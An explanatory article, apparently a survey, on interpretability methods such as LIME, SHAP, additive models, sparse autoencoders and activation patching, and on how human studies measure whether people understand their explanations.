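# How AI researchers and practitioners come to understand interpretability findings, and how that understanding is measured

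## What an interpretability finding is and who has to understand it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. A finding is a claim about a model, for example that a loan model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, or that one part of a language model represents the name of a city. An explanation communicates the finding to readers, and may be a bar chart, a diagram, a set of example texts or a plain sentence. The readers who have to use the finding include researchers who build the methods, data scientists who run them on their own models, auditors who check other people's claims, and newcomers who want to know how the technology works.

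*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which makes the reader part of the definition. The paper also observes that researchers largely judged success by a feeling of knowing it when they saw it. An explanation can match what the model computes and still lead a given reader to wrong conclusions.

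### Kinds of explanation

Feature attributions score each input to a single prediction by how much it pushed the output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input (a text with words deleted, a picture with patches greyed out) and records the model's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. When a model predicts that a patient has flu, the doctor might see sneezing and headache listed as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

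*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which scores features using a rule from game theory. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals an input's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the expected output. The credit usually depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, and hidden features are treated as absent. Whichever feature is revealed second gets all the credit, so each feature's average score is one half. A model that adds half a point for each feature produces the same scores, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell whether removing A would halve the output or reduce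 it to zero.

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. A generalised additive model (GAM) computes its output from a constant plus one term per feature, β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), and each term can be plotted as a curve. To follow one prediction, a reader looks up the value on each curve and adds them to the constant. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released a version called the explainable boosting machine, whose accuracy on five tabular datasets was comparable to that of much less readable models. It can also include terms for pairs of features, which are harder to read than single curves. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on additive models for survival analysis, contrasts these plots, which describe a GAM completely, with SHAP and LIME, which approximate a model that stays opaque. Still, as Ribeiro and colleagues noted, nobody can follow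 an additive model in which hundreds or thousands of features matter.

Language models have no such curves, so researchers look inside them. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. The list of numbers at one layer and token position is called an activation. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a list of the words the model would rate most likely if it stopped there. The list is only an approximation because the output step is meant for the format of the last layer.

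A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Readers usually see a feature as a set of passages that activate it strongly, with a short summary written by a person or another model. An attribution graph connects features of this kind into a diagram for one prompt, with arrows showing how each feature influences later ones and, finally, the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes two limits of these graphs. First, the graph comes from a substitute network that only approximates the original. Second, the raw diagram can have so many nodes and arrows that somebody must prune or group them before anyone can understand it, so readers see an edited version.

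### The Colosseum patch

The logit lens reads an activation. Activation patching changes one and records what happens to the output. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it in *PatchLens*, their paper on a browser tool for non-experts, with the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and three runs:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the tool saves its activations.
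2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts Rome.
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 the tool overwrites the activation at "um", the last fragment of "Colosseum", with the one saved at "Tower". The model now predicts Paris.

The finding is that this activation was sufficient, in this context, to change the answer from Rome to Paris. The patch does not support the stronger conclusion that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 20, though a reader might easily draw that conclusion.

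An activation at layer 20 already reflects the computation of earlier layers. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this point crucial for interpreting this type of experiment. Earlier layers may have looked up the city, so that the patch carried the answer, or the patch may have carried only the landmark's identity, and later layers looked up the city. The model would output Paris in either case. The logit lens ranks France first and Paris third for the activation at "Tower", which suggests that some information about location is present by then, but the model doesn't necessarily use the information that a researcher can recover from an activation.

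Sufficiency is also different from necessity. To test necessity, a researcher overwrites an activation in a run that behaves normally and checks whether the behaviour breaks. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a behaviour needs components A and B together. Restoring A alone in a run that lacks both won't bring the behaviour back, but breaking A alone will stop it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but breaking A doesn't stop it. Some real models have this second arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual one, and cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss.

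The result also depends on the choice of prompts, because a patch traces only what differs between the two, here the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a city, so the patch doesn't reveal whatever parts of the model handle those aspects. To find the part of the model that determines which attribute to recall, Heimersheim and Nanda would keep the Colosseum in both prompts and change only "city" to "country". Any result holds only for the prompts tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to six billion parameters, reports that even with the prompts fixed, different metrics and patching methods could lead to different results.

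### What each reader has to do

An interpretability researcher who sees the Colosseum patch has to decide what to run next. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory work, which patches components one at a time to form a hypothesis, from confirmatory work, which patches many at once to check that the proposed set of components accounts for the behaviour. A single patch is exploratory. The researcher needs to see which hypotheses are still consistent with the result, and would normally repeat the patch across layers, positions and prompt pairs before making a general claim.

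Data scientists have the more practical problem of deciding whether to trust a model and how to repair it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A data scientist reading this explanation has to recognise that it describes a fault, discount the accuracy figure, and clean the data, which depends more on knowing the subject than on knowing the method.

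An auditor has to check someone else's claim, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives a ten-step example for patching. The auditor collects the model version, code, prompts and random seeds, then confirms that the altered prompt is a normal input for the model and does change its behaviour. After recording how the model performs before any patch, the auditor reproduces part of the results and varies the metric, the seeds and the prompts. In the Colosseum example, the auditor would check whether Paris still appears when the sentence is worded differently.

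Newcomers need a correct picture of how a model produces text, but they are the least able to recognize the limits of a finding. Lincroft and colleagues remark that experts habitually add the necessary qualifications, which the output of a patch does not include. When dragging a mouse changes the output from Rome to Paris, the result looks equally decisive to people whether or not they know its limits.

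The same explanation can therefore suit one reader and fail another. Ribeiro and colleagues guessed that practitioners could understand a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while laypeople would prefer a short list of weighted features. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that readers differ in how much time they have. Someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has only moments for an explanation, while a scientist studying a large dataset may have hours.

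### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing an explanation into three levels, and their scheme is still in common use. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients and the experimenter counts the errors. They consider it important to compare the system's explanations with ones written by people, since a machine-made explanation may be better than none but worse than a colleague's. This level gives the most direct evidence but takes the most resources.

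Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task, so laypeople can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three forms. In the first, participants choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and say what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. Participants in forward simulation must predict the model's output even when that output is wrong, so the task separates understanding of the model from knowledge of the subject.

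Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a measurable property as a proxy for ease of understanding, such as the number of features in an explanation or the depth of a decision tree, and optimises it. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the property, which is a demanding condition. Decision trees were long considered readable almost by definition, but Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, point to evidence that the drawing of a tree misled people into thinking the top feature was the most important. They also cite work in which studies with real experts on real tasks produced very different results from simplified studies. Good results in a simpler evaluation therefore justify running a more realistic one but can't reliably replace it.

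### Tasks and experimental design

Barez and colleagues propose a protocol for the human part of evaluation in research on model internals, consisting of four tasks for readers. It accompanies four checks that need no readers: whether attribution scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the finding covers, whether the finding still holds when the seed or wording changes, and whether the components are causally responsible for the behaviour.

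- Prediction: readers see an explanation and forecast the model's behaviour on new inputs. For the Colosseum patch, they might get a new pair of landmarks and say what the patched model will answer.
- Identification: readers see faulty outputs and name the cause. The experimenter records accuracy and time.
- Intervention: readers propose a repair on the strength of the explanation, and the score is the share of repairs that work.
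- Agreement: several readers independently describe the same thing, for instance the passages that most strongly activate an SAE feature, and the experimenter measures how well their descriptions match each other and a machine-written one.

Unlike the other tasks, the agreement task has no right answer to check against. If five readers all decide that layer 20 stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, they agree perfectly, whether or not it does. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce: κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). If two readers agree on 80 per cent of yes-or-no labels and guessing would give 50 per cent, κ is 0.6.

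Scores on the other tasks mean little without a baseline, the result on the same task under a comparison condition. The usual baseline is a group that gets no explanation. Uplift is the difference between the two:

uplift = P(correct | with explanation) − P(correct | without explanation)

If readers predict a model's output correctly 70 per cent of the time with an explanation and 65 per cent without, the uplift is five percentage points. The 65 per cent baseline differs from the chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn, which is 25 per cent on a question with four options and 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question. Chance is often too low a standard because participants can beat it without understanding the model. If a loan model approves 80 per cent of applicants, a participant who always answers "approve" is right 80 per cent of the time. A group without explanations can pick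 up on such regularities too, so measuring uplift removes much of their effect.

Experimenters can compare conditions in two ways. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition, and random assignment makes the groups similar on average. Lincroft and colleagues chose this design to test PatchLens with 61 non-experts, so that what people learned from one tool would not help them with the other. But people differ greatly in skill, and the resulting noise means a small study may miss a moderate effect. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every condition, and comparing their own results across conditions removes much of that noise. However, participants learn or tire as they go, so the experimenter has to vary the order, and someone who has already seen an explanation can't answer the no-explanation questions as if they hadn't.

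With either design, the results still depend on who takes part. Barez and colleagues warn that expertise can confound results, because an explanation that is clear to a specialist in model internals may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa. Random assignment spreads expertise evenly between the groups of one study, but it doesn't show that an uplift measured in students would also occur in auditors.

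## Why a technically valid explanation can mislead its reader

People can find an explanation convincing even though it is wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They object that many papers conflate the two. One of their examples is a program trained on human-written justifications to write a sentence justifying each output of a model. The program learns what human justifications sound like, but nothing in its training makes its sentences reflect the model's computation.

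They also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here, because it carries legal consequences and the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Plausibility is not the same as understanding, though. A reader can believe an explanation and still misread it. Suppose a loan model adds up points for income and postcode, and one applicant's postcode costs her 30 points compared with an average postcode. Four things can happen:

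| Explanation | Faithful? | Read correctly? | What the reader concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chart shows −30 for postcode | Yes | Yes | The same application from an average postcode would score 30 points more (true) |
| A chart shows −30 for postcode | Yes | No | People in her postcode repay less often (the chart describes only the model) |
| A sentence blames her low income | No | Yes | A higher income would remove the penalty (false) |
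| A chart shows −30 for income by mistake | No | No | The bar is a bonus, so her income helped (false) |

Checking the explanation against the model would expose the sentence about income but not the reader's mistaken belief about her neighbours, because the chart is accurate.

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Their case study is highlighted words in a text. People who see the highlights attribute to the model the behaviour they would expect from a person who had marked those words, but the model may have arrived at them in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg say an explanation has aligned faithfulness if it is accurate and the model also behaved the way people infer from it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*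 (2022) adds that only an interpretation can have this property, since evidence such as a list of scores has no meaning until somebody interprets it.

### Two sets of scores for one prediction

Shapley values show how much can depend on that interpretation. SHAP reveals features one at a time, but its rule doesn't specify how to compute the expected output while some are still hidden. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the consequences with a small example. A model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1 and its average output is 0.5, so the two features' Shapley values must add up to 0.5.

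The conditional version fills in a hidden feature with values that occur together with the known ones. The interventional version draws the hidden feature from its overall distribution, as if someone had set the known feature by hand and let the other vary freely. The expected outputs are:

| Features revealed | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
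| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. On the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ is 1 too, so the model must output 1. On the interventional version x₁ could still be 0 or 1. There are two possible orders, and the scores average over them:

- Conditional: whichever feature comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each feature scores (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.
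- Interventional: x₁ raises the expected output by 0.5 in either order and x₂ never changes it. So x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0.

Both sets of scores satisfy the axioms that define the Shapley value, including the one that gives nothing to a player who never changes the total. The conditional scores can still give credit to x₂, which the model ignores, because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the axioms apply to the columns of expected outputs and not to the model itself. In the conditional column, revealing x₂ on its own does change the total. The proof that the Shapley value is unique therefore gives no basis for choosing between the columns.

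Which scores to use depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to change the output needs the interventional scores, because altering x₂ does nothing. Someone who suspects that a lender's decisions track a protected characteristic, even though the model never uses it directly, has more use for the conditional scores. Either set can mislead a reader with the other question. A conditional score of 0.25 for x₂ might persuade an applicant to change x₂ in vain. An interventional score of 0 might persuade an auditor that the output is unrelated to x₂, when x₂ predicts it perfectly in this data.

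Readers can't tell from a method's name which question its chart can help them answer. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional expectations are the right quantity, because a program's inputs cause its output regardless of how the features are related in the outside world. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using an example in which x₂ is a noisy copy of another feature, and calls conditional scores potentially misleading when features are highly correlated.

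*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) finds both versions unsatisfactory and calls the choice a "catch-22". Conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. In the example, x₁ scores 0.5 if it is the only feature in the chart, 0.25 if the chart includes its copy, and about 0.17 if there is a second copy, even though the model behaves the same way in all three cases. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different scores if they list different features.

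Interventional scores avoid this but require running the model on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur. That is harmless when the model is a known formula, but a trained model has learned little about such inputs, and its outputs there still affect the scores. Slack and others (2020), cited by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminated on realistic inputs and behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the resulting explanations looked fair.

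Another of their examples has a single feature, so the choice between versions does not arise. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the average output 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. This output is the model's maximum, and raising x to 2 would lower it to 1. Yet a positive Shapley value for an above-average x suggests that raising x further would raise the output. The Shapley value correctly accounts for the output's distance from the average, but it doesn't show how the output would change if x changed.

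Kumar and colleagues also cite social science research finding that people explain an event by contrasting it with another that could have happened instead. SHAP contrasts the output with an average, which may not be a possible outcome. In the copying example, the average is 0.5, but the model outputs only 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues add that data scientists often misread SHAP charts, and conclude that researchers should design explanations for specific uses and stop relying on mathematical correctness.

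In a reply, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, maintain that neither version is flawed and that the choice depends on the application. They illustrate it with two experiments:

- Loans: they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the top features to the average one after another, up to ten. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one.
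- Genes: they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it shares credit among correlated ones.

The loan result follows almost directly from the definitions. For a linear model, a feature's interventional score equals the change in the output when someone sets that feature to its average. The applicants were hypothetical, so nobody read the scores in either experiment. The experiments support the claim that each version suits a different question, but they don't show that a person given the scores would know which question they suited.

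*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), extends the point to all methods that split a prediction into feature scores. Each method relies on some assumption about what a missing feature means or what the input should be compared with, and the two Shapley versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, and they ask researchers to report the assumptions along with the scores. Readers would then know what a score of 0.25 measures, although they would still have to know which measure they need.

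### The interpretability illusion

Examples can mislead as easily as scores. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what single neurons represent in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. They used the common method of feeding the model many sentences, ranking them by how strongly they activate a neuron, and looking for a pattern among the top ten.

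In a single model, neuron 221 appeared to respond to different things depending on the dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they opened with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A reader who saw only the Quora results would naturally conclude that the neuron detects song titles.

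To see how common this was, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences from four datasets without knowing whether a set came from the top of a ranking or was chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, against 14 per cent of the sets chosen at random, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But both also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

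The data are part of the cause. Each dataset covers a narrow range of English, and a simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often close together and about the same topic. A reader will then find a topic, whether or not the direction encodes it. The annotators also contributed, since one found 23 patterns in 40 directions and another found 40 patterns in 25.

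Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9 per cent across all four. The 1.9 per cent is small but well above chance, so some directions do track the same thing in all four datasets, and the researchers don't conclude that neurons are meaningless.

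The top sentences did activate the neuron, and the error comes from assuming that their pattern holds for other text. The experiment used neurons from an older model, so it isn't direct evidence of how often the illusion affects SAE features, but interpreting those features involves the same inference from a handful of top examples to a general meaning. One precaution is to draw the examples from several sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew each set from at least two parts of a large mixed collection, but acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

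### What the reader already knows

Even a faithful explanation that is read correctly may not help with the decision at hand. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things a person might want to know about a case: the true answer, the model's output, and whether the model is wrong. They reviewed 32 papers with human studies and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned one of these. They then asked what an explanation could teach a perfectly rational reader who knows nothing about the task:

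1. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute an explanation from the model alone.
2. If the reader has not seen the model's output, the explanation can therefore help the reader to predict it.
3. If the reader has seen the output, the explanation adds nothing about the true answer, because the output is already the model's best guess.
4. Whether the model is wrong depends on the true answer as well as the output, so the explanation adds nothing about that either.

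One illustration is an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The alien can learn from a highlight on the word "basketball" that the model associates this string with the label "sports", but not whether the association is right, so its best policy is to accept every output.

The third step makes the strong assumption that the model contains no information that could improve its own output. If a model contained relevant information that its output didn't reflect, an explanation could in principle give that information to the reader. The argument also covers only what a rational reader could learn, and a real reader may learn less.

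Readers who know something about the task can compare the explanation with what they know. They may notice that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, or that it uses a relevant feature in the wrong direction. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the same point about mazes, where people can check a suggested route only if they know what counts as a valid path.

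A reader's intuition about which features matter can be wrong. One model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. Most people would dismiss the word as irrelevant, but Chen and colleagues give reasons why it worked. Paid writers produced the fake reviews by inventing stays at Chicago hotels, and people who make up a visit tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who trusted intuition would have rejected a useful signal and missed the chance to learn something about deception. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about errors to the explanation, such as how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important feature.

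One experiment asked 242 people online to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles, each with a made-up model's output and a highlight on the feature that supposedly mattered most. One group saw the features labelled as age and education. The other saw them as "feature A" and "feature B", which prevented people from using most of what they already knew. The group with anonymous features agreed with the model 70.64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.32 per cent for the other group.

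The effect of the explanation itself was smaller. Among the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income, agreement was 90.71 per cent when the highlight fitted these beliefs and 83.57 per cent when it did not, though the outputs were the same. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, and everyone saw an explanation, so it cannot show how much explanations improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues say that it does not directly test their theorems. It does show that people without relevant knowledge defer more, and that people with it accept an output more readily when the stated reason matches what they already think, whether or not the output is right.

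### Does validity or use come first?

The case for putting validity first starts with the fact that readers cannot check an explanation themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Readers' approval is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful, and neither is their success at a task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

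On this view, a clear false explanation is more dangerous than a confusing one, because the confusing one would at least prompt questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations from language models can conceal the models' reliance on spurious correlations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes robustness as a safeguard, arguing that explanations that hold up under changes should also tend to be faithful. How well this works depends on which changes the researcher tries. For example, testing neuron 221 on more questions from Quora might well have confirmed the song-title reading.

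The opposing view is that an explanation must also help its reader draw correct conclusions. A full printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no reader can draw a correct conclusion from it. If faithfulness were enough, every open-weight model would already have a complete explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a design study on detecting fake reviews, goes further and calls an exclusive focus on faithfulness dangerous, because it can produce a "transparency gloss", a display of the model's internals that gives people a false sense of understanding.

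Most evaluations may miss cases where a technically valid explanation misleads its reader. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that common tests, such as whether users make better decisions, do not directly show whether users understood the explanation. It cites studies in which people read more into image or text heatmaps than the heatmaps supported, and one in which highly comprehensible explanations still led to inaccurate interpretations.

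The two positions are compatible if each is treated as a requirement. Making the random-highlight tool clearer would not make its explanations true. Computing the score of 0.25 more precisely would not help an applicant who takes it as advice to change x₂. Advocates of both positions accept this. Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper requires more than faithfulness, and *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* acknowledges that persuasive accounts with only a weak connection to the model are dangerous. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for examining explanations, states that an explanation must be faithful and stable, but that these properties do not guarantee that anybody can act on it.

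*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tries to cover both requirements with one test. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The random highlights would fail because they don't help anyone predict what the model would do with a different text. But an explanation can fail either because it is false or because the observer misread it, and a false explanation can also pass. In the copying example, "the model outputs x₂" is false but predicts every output correctly, since x₁ and x₂ never differ in the data. Only an artificial input such as (0, 1) would reveal the error. Explanations therefore need to be both checked against the model and tested with readers.

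The two requirements compete when somebody has to simplify an explanation. Pruning an attribution graph makes it easier to read but leaves out part of what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, so that a method can count as faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. This is currently hard because the available measures rest on different assumptions and, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports, their results vary across tasks and models. What a simplification can safely leave out also depends on the reader. An explanation for a loan applicant can omit the fact that x₂ predicts the decision, but an auditor looking for indirect discrimination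 needs to know it.

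## Experiments that ask people to predict the model

People who understand a model should be able to predict what it will do. Forward simulation tests this on new inputs, while counterfactual simulation tests it on edited versions of an input whose output participants have already seen. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted participants to come up with the edits. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) instead supplied the edits and asked participants only for the model's new output, which made it practical to collect many answers.

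The score is the uplift, which is how much more accurately people predict the model's decisions when they have seen explanations. Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects 20 new loan applications. A group that has seen only the model's past decisions predicts 12 of the 20 correctly, or 60 per cent. A second group has also studied explanations of those past decisions and predicts 13 correctly, or 65 per cent, so the uplift is five percentage points.

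### How an explanation can give away the answer

Suppose the second group also gets a SHAP chart for each of the 20 new applications. The bars and the average output add up to the model's score, so participants can work out every decision by addition. They get all 20 right and the uplift rises to 40 points, though they may know no more than before about how the model treats income or postcode. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, a heatmap that encodes only the model's prediction, which would let anyone score perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

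Hase and Bansal found this problem in three earlier studies, which had tested people on the same inputs used in the explanations. One remedy is to explain some inputs and test people on others, without showing any explanations during the test. Counterfactual tests can show the explanation during the test because it covers only the original input, and people have to predict the output for an edited version. But if edits rarely change the output, participants can do well by repeating the original output, so Hase and Bansal chose edits that had an even chance of changing it.

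Participants can also score well by ignoring the model. If a model classifies 80 per cent of film reviews correctly, someone who judges every review correctly will match the model 80 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which makes this strategy no better than guessing at random. They also required an answer to every question. If people could skip questions, an explanation that applied to only a few inputs would look more useful than it was.

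### Five methods on text and tables

With these safeguards, Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two kinds of neural network. One kind classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five methods:

- LIME listed five features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule under which the model would very probably make the same prediction, for example that the text contains a certain word.
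- Prototype showed the known example that the model treated as most similar to the input, and the features that mattered most to the match. It required a network built to classify inputs in this way.
- Decision Boundary changed the input one feature at a time until the prediction flipped, and showed the model's evidence at each step.
- Composite combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with different data and a different method, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The forward test had four steps:

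1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs, first without and then with explanations of its predictions on the original inputs. The table shows the change in accuracy between the two rounds, in percentage points. Hase and Bansal give one number for each 95 per cent confidence interval, and the table uses it as the distance from the estimate to either end, which fits their p-values. The text and tabular columns combine both tests, and the other two columns group the same answers by test.

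| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
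| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data and for Prototype in the counterfactual test. Even if no method worked, about one in 20 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The other intervals are too wide to show that a method is useless. The interval for LIME on text, for example, runs from a loss of nine points to a gain of eleven.

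Colin and colleagues criticise the fixed order of the rounds because people may improve just by studying the same examples twice. Practice probably doesn't account for all of LIME's gain on tabular data, since participants with the Composite explanations had the same practice and barely improved. But practice may account for some of the gain, so how much of it is due to LIME is uncertain.

An example from the counterfactual test shows why explanations may fail to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor's rule applied only to text containing "bittersweet", which the edit had removed. LIME listed five words with tiny weights, which gave no sign that changing three of them would flip the prediction. After seeing the explanations,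 participants got only 7 of 13 answers right. No reviewer would write the edited sentence, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that such sentences are common among their text edits.

Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed the reasons for a prediction. On tabular data, Composite had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but almost no effect on accuracy. For the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal estimated how the chance of a correct answer changed as a rating rose from 4 to 5. The interval for that change ran from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points for text and from −2.6 to +5.3 for tabular data. These results give no reason to expect that people can pick out the explanations that help them predict, though they don't rule out a small relationship between ratings and accuracy.

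### Letting people experiment with the model

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned, because they couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people more opportunity to learn. Its two models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify only about 60 per cent of these reviews correctly, so they have few firm expectations to confuse with the model's behaviour. The linear model, which added up a weight for each word, was 87.8 per cent accurate, and the BERT-based model was 89.8 per cent accurate.

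In each training round, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the answer, and then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident. The prediction, the confidence and any highlighted words updated as they typed. They were allowed to paraphrase but not to change what the guest had experienced. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so people had less to remember. The 173 participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's response to roughly 225 different texts.

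The explanations did not help participants predict the model. For the linear model, participants without explanations guessed 53.1 per cent of the predictions correctly, and those who saw the word weights guessed 54.5 per cent. For BERT, participants guessed 57.1 per cent correctly without explanations and between 55.7 and 60.5 per cent with various kinds of explanation, including LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant.

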